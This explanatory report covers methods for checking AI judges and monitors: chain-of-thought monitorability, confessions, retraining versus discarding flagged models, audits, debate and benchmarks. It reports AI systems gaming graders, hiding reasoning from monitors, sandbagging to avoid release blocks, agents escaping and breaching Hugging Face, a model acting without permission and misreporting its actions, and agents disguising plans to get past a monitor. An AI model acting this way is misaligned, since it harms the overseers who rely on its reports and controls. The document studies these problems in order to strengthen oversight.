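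According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed about 8% of the chains of thought to the reward function when Anthropic trained Claude Mythos. The same error had affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time. A different error had already exposed a smaller number of chains of thought in Opus 4.6.

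An accident like this is hard to notice from the monitor's results. If a model learns during training to leave incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning, the monitor raises fewer alarms, just as it would if the model had stopped misbehaving. The developer has to find the error in the training code or compare the model with one trained without the error.

The reasoning can also become less useful to a monitor even when no grader ever sees it. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* gave a reason for optimism: a model that can't shape its written reasoning will have trouble hiding things from a monitor. By November the company was less hopeful. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) tracks how well a model can reason without writing anything down and how well it can control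 what it writes. Models that predict text better after pretraining reason better without writing, as do some with changed architectures. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase control. The researchers call these two measures imperfect proxies but expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

A developer who keeps graders away from the reasoning still has to check regularly whether the reasoning is informative. OpenAI now does this during training and before release, as its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains.

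### Rewarding a separate confession

A developer can ask a model what it did wrong instead of reading its activations or reasoning. OpenAI announced one such method in December 2025, which eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils ‘Confessions’ Method to Make AI Models Honest* (2025) describes as a proof of concept. After the model answers, it receives a second request for a *confession*, which lists the requirements the answer should have met, states whether it met each one, and notes any uncertainties. A judge scores the confession only for honesty, and the score doesn't affect the reward for the answer.

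The method would fail if the company lowered a report's reward whenever the policy admitted to inventing a study, because the policy would then earn more by staying silent. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compare the arrangement to an anonymous tip line where a model can turn itself in for a reward while keeping whatever it gained by cheating.

Unlike a probe used only to raise an alarm, a confession becomes a training signal, and its judge can make mistakes. Barak and colleagues argue that honesty will usually be the easiest way to score well, not that this judge is harder to fool. Suppose a programming task is so hard that the model has a 10% chance of solving it and a 50% chance of tricking the grader with a fake solution, so faking it scores higher on average. In the confession, a denial might also fool the judge half the time, but an honest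 admission is easy to write and verify, since the model can point to the trick. If the judge accepts honest admissions more than half the time, admitting the trick scores higher on average than denying it.

They tested this by using the same weak model to judge both answers and confessions. The tasks set word counts. One asked for a letter from a chef whose sentences had to alternate between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the policy learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after a sentence, whatever its real length. During training, the judge got worse at noticing broken rules in the answers, but the confessions became more accurate and ended close to 100%.

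The judge could do this because a confession told it where to look, and counting the words in one sentence is much easier than finding everything wrong with a letter. The council's reader is in a worse position because it always believes that the ministry studies it reads about exist. If the policy admits that a study doesn't exist, the reader may decide that the admission is false. If the policy denies having invented anything, the reader will certainly agree. The policy would then get more reward for the denial. Honesty gets more reward when the judge accepts true admissions more often than false denials, and a systematic error can make the judge do the opposite on exactly the questions where the company needs the confession.

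Barak and colleagues also tested confessions on kinds of misbehaviour that the training hadn't focused on, and had another model sort the results. When a model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to say that it had broken a requirement, where before it had often said it was unsure. Training changed little when the model hadn't misbehaved, since models rarely confessed to things they hadn't done. The results varied between tests, and trained models seemed to confess less on a test for *sandbagging*, or deliberately doing badly. Many of these cases were borderline because the models admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say they had done so to stay under a score that would have blocked their release.

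Confessions often gave a monitor less information than the chain of thought did, though adding them helped in some tests. Barak and colleagues point out that many of these tests measured whether a hint had influenced the model, which isn't really misconduct. A model may also answer honestly about everything on the list and omit a problem nobody thought to ask about. Models are also less likely to confess when they have broken a rule out of confusion, so confessions tend to miss honest mistakes, as lie detectors do.

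The confession judge needs no correct labels, so OpenAI could add confessions to all its ordinary training, not just to special test cases. But for tasks without an answer key, nobody would know how often the confessions were true.

### Discarding a model or training on the alarm

When a detector raises an alarm about a finished model, the developer can discard the model and train another, or keep training it until the alarm stops. Both end with a model that passes the test, but the risks can be very different.

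Suppose one training run in ten produces a bad model, and the detector catches 90% of the bad models and never flags a good one. Of 1,000 runs, 900 produce good models and 100 produce bad ones, 10 of which the detector misses. If the developer discards each flagged model and starts a new run until one passes, 10 in 910 released models are bad, or about 1.1%.

Now suppose the developer trains on the alarm instead, and the models learn to avoid triggering it without getting better. There are still 100 bad models, but the detector now catches only 10. The other 90 pass along with the 900 good ones, so 9.1% of releases are bad, compared with 10% if there were no detector.

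*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the Alignment Forum, makes this argument with more pessimistic numbers. In its example, nine in ten training ideas produce a misaligned model, and a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If the developer tries ideas at random until a model passes, that model has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the developer instead trains with a penalty for failing the test, and any failing model can pass after a tiny change to its parameters, the chance is probably still 10%.

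The post illustrates this with two people who each want to give a million pounds to someone who speaks French. Alice asks passers-by to translate a phrase and gives the money to the first who can. Bob puts up a poster announcing the phrase, and the first person to see it looks up the translation.

The 50% follows from the assumptions. The 10% is a guess about how training would behave, and experiments by Cundy and Gleave suggest that the figure depends on the circumstances. Training with a probe that caught 95% of lies gave a fairly honest policy. If training on the alarm fixed nine bad models in ten, only 0.9% of releases would be bad even with the catch rate down to 10%, which is slightly better than discarding.

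The developer can't easily tell which has happened. In the bad case, about 1 run in 100 still sets off the alarm, and in the good case about 1 in 1,000. A company that trains a handful of large models a year would probably see no alarms either way.

Discarding has its own weakness, which a commenter on the post identified. The calculation assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently, but more likely, if one idea fails, similar ideas will fail too. Suppose that one training recipe in ten is bad, rather than one run in ten, and that every run with a bad recipe produces a bad model. A developer who keeps rerunning a bad recipe will get a bad model that the detector misses after about ten attempts. The developer should therefore treat repeated alarms as evidence that the recipe is bad and stop rerunning it.

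| What the developer does | Bad share of releases |
|---|---|
| Releases every model | 10% |
| Discards flagged models and tries again, with independent runs | 1.1% |
| Trains on the alarm, with the same number of bad models and a 10% catch rate | 9.1% |
| Discards flagged models, but one recipe in ten is always bad | 10% |
| Does the same but abandons a recipe after three alarms in a row | 2.9% |

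Starting over also weakens the separation between the detector and training, because a developer who adjusts the next run after each alarm is searching for models that pass. The post accepts that this can overfit the test but argues that in machine learning it has been a much smaller problem than training on the test. It can still go wrong, as when agents in Anthropic's weak-to-strong study exploited a score that they could only query.

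*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post, objects to treating training measures and test measures as entirely separate. Ordinary training already includes many signals related to alignment, and it would be odd to remove them all. The reply argues that developers should train on some measures and hold others in reserve. What they hold back determines how well they can measure alignment and how hard it is to try again.

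Thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after internal testing. The model was less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had taken, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI hopes to put the same base model through further reinforcement learning. That would be partly a fresh start and partly a repair, because the pretraining stays and the later training changes. If the new training rewards doing well on the same tests, the next model's results on them will be less informative.

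A company also has to believe an alarm before it will act on it. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that a reading from inside a model probably won't convince enough people by itself. In the GPT-6.1 case, the tests had found bad behaviour. Cancelling a release because of a probe's score alone might have been harder, especially after OpenAI had overridden its own testers' doubts about GPT-4o.

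### What the detector itself was tested on

To measure the 90% catch rate in these examples, a developer needs a set of models or answers that somebody knows to be bad. Counting alarms isn't enough, because missed cases don't raise one. The knowledge that they are bad can't come from the judge, or the detector will learn to agree with the judge.

Cundy and Gleave had a set of known lies because AI models had written them on request. Even so, they chose the probe's alarm threshold on only about 300 examples, too few to set it precisely enough for catch rates below about 50%, or to tell a false-alarm rate of zero from one of 0.1%. The uncertainty is larger for a developer with fewer known cases. If a detector catches all 20 known bad models, its true catch rate could still plausibly be as low as 86%, and that assumes the next bad model is like those 20.

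A detector kept out of the training signal may still miss the flaws that training produces. In the 2024 study of human evaluators by Wen and colleagues, a probe method that worked on deliberately trained flaws failed on those that reward training had produced. Cundy and Gleave warn that when real deception is rare, developers may have to train a detector on made-up lies and then use it on the policy's own lies.

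The labels can also be doubtful. *Misalignment classifiers*, a post on why these detectors are hard to evaluate, points out that the same wrong answer may be a lie from one model and a mistake from another. Similarly, an agent may fail a test of dangerous abilities on purpose or because it can't do the task. Someone who labels from the transcripts alone can't tell which. Some cases are clear, such as when an agent tampers with the program that scores it and can later report that it knew this was against the rules. A detector that performs well on clear cases may do much worse on the rest.

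OpenAI tested its new monitors by replaying the records of the Hugging Face attack. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had expanded the monitoring because of that incident and knew what to look for. The monitors did better on a more informative test in September, when a model in training reached the internet through a gap in the network settings. They flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. However, an incident that the monitors missed would appear in the statistics only if somebody found it by other means.

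*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November 2026. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside the company for four months. They will test four claims, including that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind a model's attempt to subvert its developers. Apollo plans to publish its conclusions and list the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential details, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

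## Checks that do not depend on the judge's opinion

Detectors that read a model's activations or reasoning look for signs of misbehaviour and tend to miss honest mistakes. A developer can also check the answers against something other than the judge's verdict, such as a specialist's opinion, a deliberately planted error, or what happened after people followed the advice. Most of these checks take more resources than having the same judge read the answer again, and any of them can reintroduce the judge's weaknesses.

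### Laypeople with help, scored by experts

In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed practising the oversight of superhuman systems on tasks where a model already does better than some people but worse than others. The design became known as *sandwiching*, because the model's ability lies between those of two groups of people. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes three roles:

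- a non-expert, who wants something done but can't do it or check the result without help
- a model that is capable of the task but may not do what the non-expert wants
- an expert who can reliably evaluate the output

The non-expert supervises the model using an oversight method such as debate, and researchers then measure how far the result falls short of what expert supervision achieves. For the council reports, the non-expert would be the company's usual reader and the expert would be a transport economist, whose opinion would not be used until the end. The expert's role is to prevent a problem raised by one critic of Cotra's proposal, who warned that researchers who judged success by human feedback alone would end up with systems that only look good to their supervisors.

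In 2022, Bowman and colleagues had people answer difficult questions while chatting with a language model. People using the model did better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues later reanalysed the data in their study of confirmation bias and found a less encouraging explanation. On questions of factual knowledge, participants who exchanged more than one round of messages with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Many participants may simply have relied on their own knowledge when they knew the answer and trusted the model when they didn't.

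A person who answers the questions they know and copies the model on the rest can score higher than either would alone, without anyone catching a mistake. Suppose the person knows the answers to 30% of the questions and the model gets 75% right, including 75% of those the person knows. Together they score 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.75, or 82.5%. The extra 7.5 points come entirely from things the person knows and the model doesn't, so they disappear as models learn more.

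For their experiments, Recchia and colleagues chose questions that were hard for people without specialist training, and told participants that the model was usually but not always right. The simple oversight methods they tried gave no overall advantage, though participants who read arguments for both answers did better when the model was wrong. In another experiment, participants researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. A sandwiching experiment should therefore compare an oversight method with simply trusting the model, as well as with an unaided layperson.

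Sandwiching takes expert time only while researchers are testing a method. It shows whether the method works on that task with those people, but it does not check the reports a company produces next month. It also assumes that the expert knows more than the reader. If the economist and the reader both believe that the same invented ministry studies are real, researchers will measure only a small gap between them, which looks like success.

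On the hardest questions, there may be no expert who knows the right answer. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) deals with questions that cross several specialisms, where a specialist such as a cardiologist can still be sure that one of the options is wrong. This partial knowledge can be used to estimate a model's error rate. Suppose each question has four options, and a specialist rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. A wrong answer will match the excluded option a third of the time, so a model that picks the excluded option on 10% of questions is wrong on about 30%. The estimate fails if some wrong options are harder to exclude than others, because training could steer the model towards those.

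### Re-grading a random sample

The company could ask the economist to re-grade a random sample of the reports its reader has approved. If a fraction $p$ of approved reports are wrong, the chance that $n$ of them include at least one wrong report is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If 2% of reports are wrong, a sample of 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one wrong report. Checking the sample at two hours per report would take the economist 300 hours. But the economist still has to recognise a wrong report when reading it. If persuasive errors fool the economist four times out of five, the effective error rate falls to 0.4%, and the chance of finding a wrong report falls to 45%.

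| Share of wrong reports the expert recognises | Chance of finding at least one in 150, if 2% are wrong | Sample needed for a 95% chance | Error rates that a clean sample of 150 rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 95% | 149 | Above about 2% |
| Half | 78% | 299 | Above about 4% |
| One in five | 45% | 748 | Above about 10% |

When the economist finds no errors, the company sees the same thing in every row. It will probably take this as evidence that the error rate is below 2%, though it could be 10%.

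Re-grading some of the rejected reports as well as some of the approved ones would remove the ambiguity in the company's average reward. In the worked example where training fooled the reader, the reader approved 875 of 1,000 reports, of which 400 were wrong, and rejected 125, of which 25 were right. Random samples from both piles would show that about 54% of the approved reports and 20% of the rejected ones are right. Weighting these by pile size gives an accuracy of 50%, although the average reward is 0.875.

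People asked to oversee an AI system tend not to choose random samples on their own. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes workshops in which subject experts supervised an AI system that graded students' tests. Most wanted to grade every test themselves and compare the results, which saves no work. Some proposed looking mainly at tests where they expected the system to struggle, such as those with full marks, no marks or unusual answers. This is a sensible way to find expected mistakes, but a policy that has learned to please the reader will produce wrong reports that look ordinary. A hand-picked sample also can't show the overall error rate. The company could use a random sample to estimate that rate and a hand-picked one to find particular problems.

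It should also decide beforehand what to do with the results. If it lowers the reward for every report that the economist marks as wrong, the economist becomes a second judge, and training will begin to favour the errors that both judges miss. An economist who catches nearly every error at the start could end up in the bottom row of the table.

### Errors planted on purpose

To find out how many errors the economist misses, the company needs reports with known errors, and the simplest way to get them is to insert the errors itself. OpenAI did this in 2024 when it developed CriticGPT, a model that reviews code. Contractors inserted bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written, then described each bug as if they had found it during a review. CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported more bugs that didn't exist.

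The company could add an invented ministry study to each of 50 sound reports and mix the altered reports into the reader's pile. If the reader approves 40 of them, the miss rate is about 80%, though with only 50 reports the true rate is probably between 67% and 89%. Planting errors in the economist's pile would help the company interpret the audit. If the economist finds one genuine error among 150 reports but catches only a fifth of the planted ones, the true error rate is probably nearer 3.3% than 0.7%. The test should also include some sound reports, since a reader who rejects everything would catch every planted error. The company must also keep the planted reports out of the training data, or the reader's approvals will reward the planted errors.

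Planting errors to test the judge costs less than a large audit, though writing a convincing error takes skill. The main weakness is that people plant only the errors they can think of. If everyone at a company trusts ministry studies, for example, nobody will think to plant a fake one. The errors that remain after training are also the ones that got past the judge, and they may look quite different from the planted ones. A low miss rate on planted errors is therefore weaker evidence that the judge is reliable than it seems, though a high one is still a clear warning.

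### Rejecting an answer for the right reason

A reader may reject a report with a planted error because they dislike its tone, without noticing the error. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) says that a novice judging an AI's medical answer may look at its tone or length, while a clinician considers whether it recognises how urgent the problem is, separates established treatments from disputed ones, and is no more confident than the evidence allows. If the reader rejects reports containing invented studies because the prose is dull, the miss rate will look low, and training will produce livelier reports that still contain invented studies.

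*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, AAAI 2026) tested how often AI models that correctly reject a solution also give the correct reason. Its questions came from fields such as medicine, science and programming, and each had a long worked solution. Experts had confirmed that the solution was sound or marked where it went wrong. Some errors came from AI models answering the questions, and experts or models inserted others on purpose. Eight AI models then had to decide whether each solution was correct and, if it wasn't, describe the error.

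The researchers scored the verdicts by F1, which combines the share of sound solutions that a model accepts with the share of its accepted solutions that are sound. A perfect score is 1. No model is best in every column of this table.

| Material | Best model, verdict (F1) | Best model, names the real error | Human expert, names the real error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical answers | 0.94 | 80% | 34% |
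| Graduate-level science | 0.80 | 69% | not measured |
| Arguments about whether a program works | 0.97 | 77% | 60% |
| Arguments that reach the right verdict for a wrong reason | not applicable | 40% | 26% |

F1 and the percentages are different measures, so the gap between columns is only a rough guide, and comparing models on the same measure is more informative. On the science questions, GPT-4o's verdicts were about as good as those of Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini, but it was worse at identifying what was wrong. A company that chose its judge by verdicts alone would have found little difference among the three.

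The last row is the most relevant to debate. The models had to spot the error in an argument that reached the right verdict on a program but misidentified the fault. The best model did so 40% of the time. The experts disagreed with one another, so some of these cases may be ambiguous. But if judges accept a wrong objection as readily as a right one, Bob will learn to make whichever is easier, and a study that counts only correct verdicts won't detect this.

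Checking reasons takes a lot of work, because an expert has to both establish that there is an error and locate it. Recchia and colleagues used a Claude model to compare the models' descriptions with the experts', so part of their measurement also depends on an AI judge.

### Waiting to see what happens

Whether traffic fell after a city introduced a charge does not depend on anyone's opinion. But people usually rate a chatbot's advice when they receive it, so they have to guess how it will turn out. *RLHS: Mitigating Misalignment in RLHF with Hindsight Simulation* (Liang et al., 2025) tests a way to delay the rating. A language model simulated what would happen after a chatbot gave advice, such as whether a customer would find that a recommended product lacked a feature they needed. The chatbot then trained on ratings made with knowledge of that simulated result. It served real users' goals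 better than a chatbot trained on immediate ratings.

Simulating the outcome avoids the delay, but the check then depends on the simulator's judgment. A simulator can easily predict that a customer who needed a certain feature will be disappointed by a product without it. To assess a traffic charge, it would have to predict the traffic, and if it shares the policy's mistaken belief in a 40% cut, the simulated outcome will appear to confirm that belief.

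Real outcomes don't depend on the judge's opinion, but they don't show what a rejected option would have done. If a report persuades a council not to introduce a charge, the council never finds out what the charge would have done. A policy that learns from outcomes could therefore give bad advice to do nothing without being corrected.

The company could instead require each report to include predictions that come due within a year, with probabilities. A standard score for each prediction is $(p - o)^2$, where $p$ is the predicted probability, $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower is better. If a predicted 30% drop in traffic doesn't happen, a report that gave it a 90% chance scores 0.81, and one that gave it a 20% chance scores 0.04. The score doesn't depend on whether a reader finds the report convincing. Someone other than the policy must choose the questions, though,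 or the policy will predict things that everyone already expects.

Outcomes can also improve the judges. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that forecasters who use structured methods and regularly check how accurate their confidence is do much better than experts who don't. Learning from outcomes takes time, and it works only for questions that are answered while the judge is still in the job.

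### Panels of different models

Adding judges from other companies is much cheaper because it takes only computing time. Models from different developers should share fewer errors than copies of one model, but they still share some. Goel and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that AI judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and that the mistakes of more capable models were more alike.

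Suppose two judges each approve 20% of wrong reports. If their errors are independent, both approve a wrong report 4% of the time. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, the figure is

$$0.2^2 + 0.6 \times 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.136$$

so more than three times as many wrong reports get past the panel. The company can't see this number, but it can see how often the judges disagree. With independent errors they disagree on 32% of wrong reports, and with correlated errors on 13%. A company that takes agreement as a sign of reliability would prefer the worse panel.

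Disagreement between judges is still useful because the company can use it to choose which reports to send to the economist. Agreement is less informative, so the random audit should include reports that every judge approved.

### A fact-checker that the judge controls

A small experiment in 2026 kept a single judge and gave it a fact-checker. An AI model wrote descriptions of three fictional worlds and 106 questions about them, each with a right answer and a plausible wrong one. Two copies of the open model Llama 3.3 70B could read the descriptions and debated each question, one arguing for each answer. The judge was either the same model or a much smaller one, and could read only the debate. It could also ask another copy of Llama 3.3 70B, which had the descriptions, whether they supported a particular assertion, and the reply could be yes, no or not addressed.

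| Questions the judge could ask | Dishonest side won, larger judge | Dishonest side won, smaller judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not tested |

Each figure comes from 318 debates, except the one for 20 questions, which comes from 39. When the larger judge could ask two questions, it sided with the dishonest debater in about 30 debates, compared with 6 when it couldn't ask any.

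The experimenter read the debates that the judges got right without the fact-checker and wrong with it. About 60% of the larger judge's new mistakes began with a misleading reply from the fact-checker. In one, the judge asked whether an organisation had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text recorded the payment and didn't mention any dispute, so the reply should have been "not addressed", but the fact-checker answered no. The judge then held this against the honest debater. About 80% of the smaller judge's new mistakes came from checking a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater and taking the confirmation as support for the whole case.

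The fact-checker knew things that the judge didn't, but the judge chose what to ask and decided what the replies meant. A better fact-checker would fix the misleading replies, and a more capable judge might ask better questions. One person ran this experiment on one family of models and did not train any debater against the judge. Such training would give a debater a reason to fill its statements with true but irrelevant facts for the judge to confirm.

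### Accepting a claim only on passed checks

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, propose a procedure that leaves the judge much less room for interpretation. It borrows from *interactive proofs*, in which a verifier with limited computing power questions a powerful prover that it doesn't trust. Their main example is an AI system that draws up a conference schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. The organiser proceeds as follows:

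1. Before any discussion, write a complete list of requirements from the schedule, such as "Lee's two sessions do not overlap".
2. Draw a requirement at random, ask the AI system for the relevant entries, and compare them with the original records.
3. Reject the schedule if the check fails.
4. If the check passes, multiply a running score, which starts at 1, by a fixed factor.
5. Accept the schedule when the score reaches $1/\delta$, where $\delta$ is the highest tolerable chance of accepting a false claim. Reject it if time runs out first.

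The organiser can also ask the AI system for explanations, which may help it decide what to look at next, but only passed checks count towards the score, however persuasive the system is.

The factor depends on two numbers. The first, $q$, is the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that the organiser carries out correctly. The other, $c$, is the lowest chance that the organiser does carry it out correctly. A false claim then passes with probability at most

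$$\bar{q} = 1 - c\,(1-q)$$

and each pass multiplies the score by $1/\bar{q}$. If every check is carried out perfectly and would expose a false claim half the time, each pass doubles the score. With $\delta$ at 5%, the score has to reach 20, which takes five passes. A false claim survives five such checks at most once in 32 attempts. Zhang and colleagues prove that the 5% limit holds even if the AI system adapts its replies to everything the organiser has asked.

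The best case is a check on a large matrix multiplication, where a short random test exposes a wrong product at least half the time. Under the assumptions made about human reliability, five such tests accept a wrong product at most 3.3% of the time. The limit is 6.2% when a person does the whole multiplication by hand, because people make slips in long calculations.

The procedure works much less well for the conference schedule. If the schedule has 100 requirements and only one fails, each random draw has a 1% chance of finding it. Zhang and colleagues calculate that if the organiser carries out 90% of checks correctly, the schedule must pass more than 300 checks to be accepted. In that time, the organiser could check all 100 requirements twice and, if the slips were independent, would miss the failed one only 1% of the time. Every extra check also gives a sound schedule another chance to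 fail, through a slip by the organiser or a poor reply. The procedure is therefore worthwhile mainly when each check has a good chance of exposing a false claim.

The judge's blind spot still affects the result through $c$. The proof requires this number to hold in every situation, including when the AI system words a truthful reply to make the check harder, so an average success rate over many people or tasks isn't enough. Suppose the council reader has to check that the ministry studies exist and carries out 90% of ordinary checks correctly. On ministry studies the true figure is zero, since the reader always believes they exist, and a correct calculation would give no credit for a pass. If a company used 90%, its score would rise to the threshold on checks that could never fail. The company could avoid this by searching the library catalogue instead of using the reader for that check,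 but only if it already suspected the reader.

The procedure also needs claims that are definitely true or false. It could test whether each source in a report exists, but not whether the source is right or whether the charge will help the city over thirty years. Zhang and colleagues have not tested it on people.

The simulations replaced the human with a second AI model that questioned the first freely, without the random checks or the score. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was instructed to defend wrong answers to 198 graduate-level science questions, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 6% of them. Haiku accepted 9% when the instructions added that the verifier was a smaller model and that Sonnet should keep up a convincing defence, but the difference could be chance. On a harder test called Humanity's Last Exam, where Sonnet answered honestly, Haiku accepted 32% of its wrong first answers and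 25% of its right ones unchanged. That gap could also be chance, but there is no sign that the answers Haiku approved on those questions were more likely to be right.

### Benchmarks the researchers never see

When the errors are of a known kind, a developer can check for them with a *benchmark*, a fixed set of test cases with a scoring rule. In Anthropic's weak-to-strong study, agents that could query a score without limit found ways to exploit it. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a later study designed to make that harder. Each team of five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce one kind of bad behaviour in a small open model. The ten kinds included deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks, which are harmful requests disguised to get past a model's refusals.

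Each agent worked in a cycle:

1. It proposed a training method and described it in a short paper, which it couldn't change after seeing the results.
2. A monitor, also Claude Opus 4.8, read the code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model's answers.
3. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes.
4. A separate program scored the model on three to five benchmarks. The agent knew their names but never saw their questions.

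For each behaviour, the researchers also kept one benchmark that the agents' instructions never mentioned, and stored it where the agents' programs couldn't reach it.

The score on each visible benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved. The researchers combined these scores with a geometric mean, which gives a lower result than an ordinary average when the scores are uneven. A method that closed 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks would score 40% overall, compared with 57% under an ordinary average. A method that made no progress on one benchmark would score zero overall.

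The best methods closed from 26% of the gap for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking. On all ten behaviours, the top method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark, and the gains carried over to larger models. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. Each agent cost about $4 an hour, while human experts received $150 an hour. The best agent methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers, though the humans couldn't revise their ideas and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

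Chen and colleagues still confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most often, an agent resubmitted the same model so that random variation might raise its score. Others wrote training data in the format of a benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the monitor. Only one of the 39 attempts reached the top three for its behaviour, and the researchers never reported a cheating method as the best. They note that their agents weren't trying hard to escape detection, and that they searched for cheating after the runs.

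Other checks were less strict than they sound. To make sure that better behaviour didn't reduce general ability, the researchers rejected any method whose model did clearly worse on tests of knowledge, maths and following instructions. All the reported methods passed, yet they all lowered the score for following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. That test used only 200 prompts, so it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points, and a method could pass despite a sizeable loss.

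The study still relied partly on AI judges. Some benchmarks compare an answer with a fixed key, but others use a language model to grade it. In the final audit, Claude Sonnet 4.6 both invented the test situations and scored the replies. The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 5 fix an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 by optimising the audit score itself. The score reached 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. This result depends much more on an AI judge than the others do, and a weakness in the audit could have affected both the training and the score.

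Chen and colleagues chose these ten behaviours because public benchmarks for them already existed, and they don't claim that the results extend to research that is hard to supervise. If a failure is new, or too rare in weaker models for anyone to have built a test, the agents have no score to improve. Other failures may appear only after days of work, and testing for them would take many long runs. A benchmark also doesn't help if nobody uses it. Public tests for sycophancy existed by 2023, but OpenAI released the April 2025 GPT-4o update without one.
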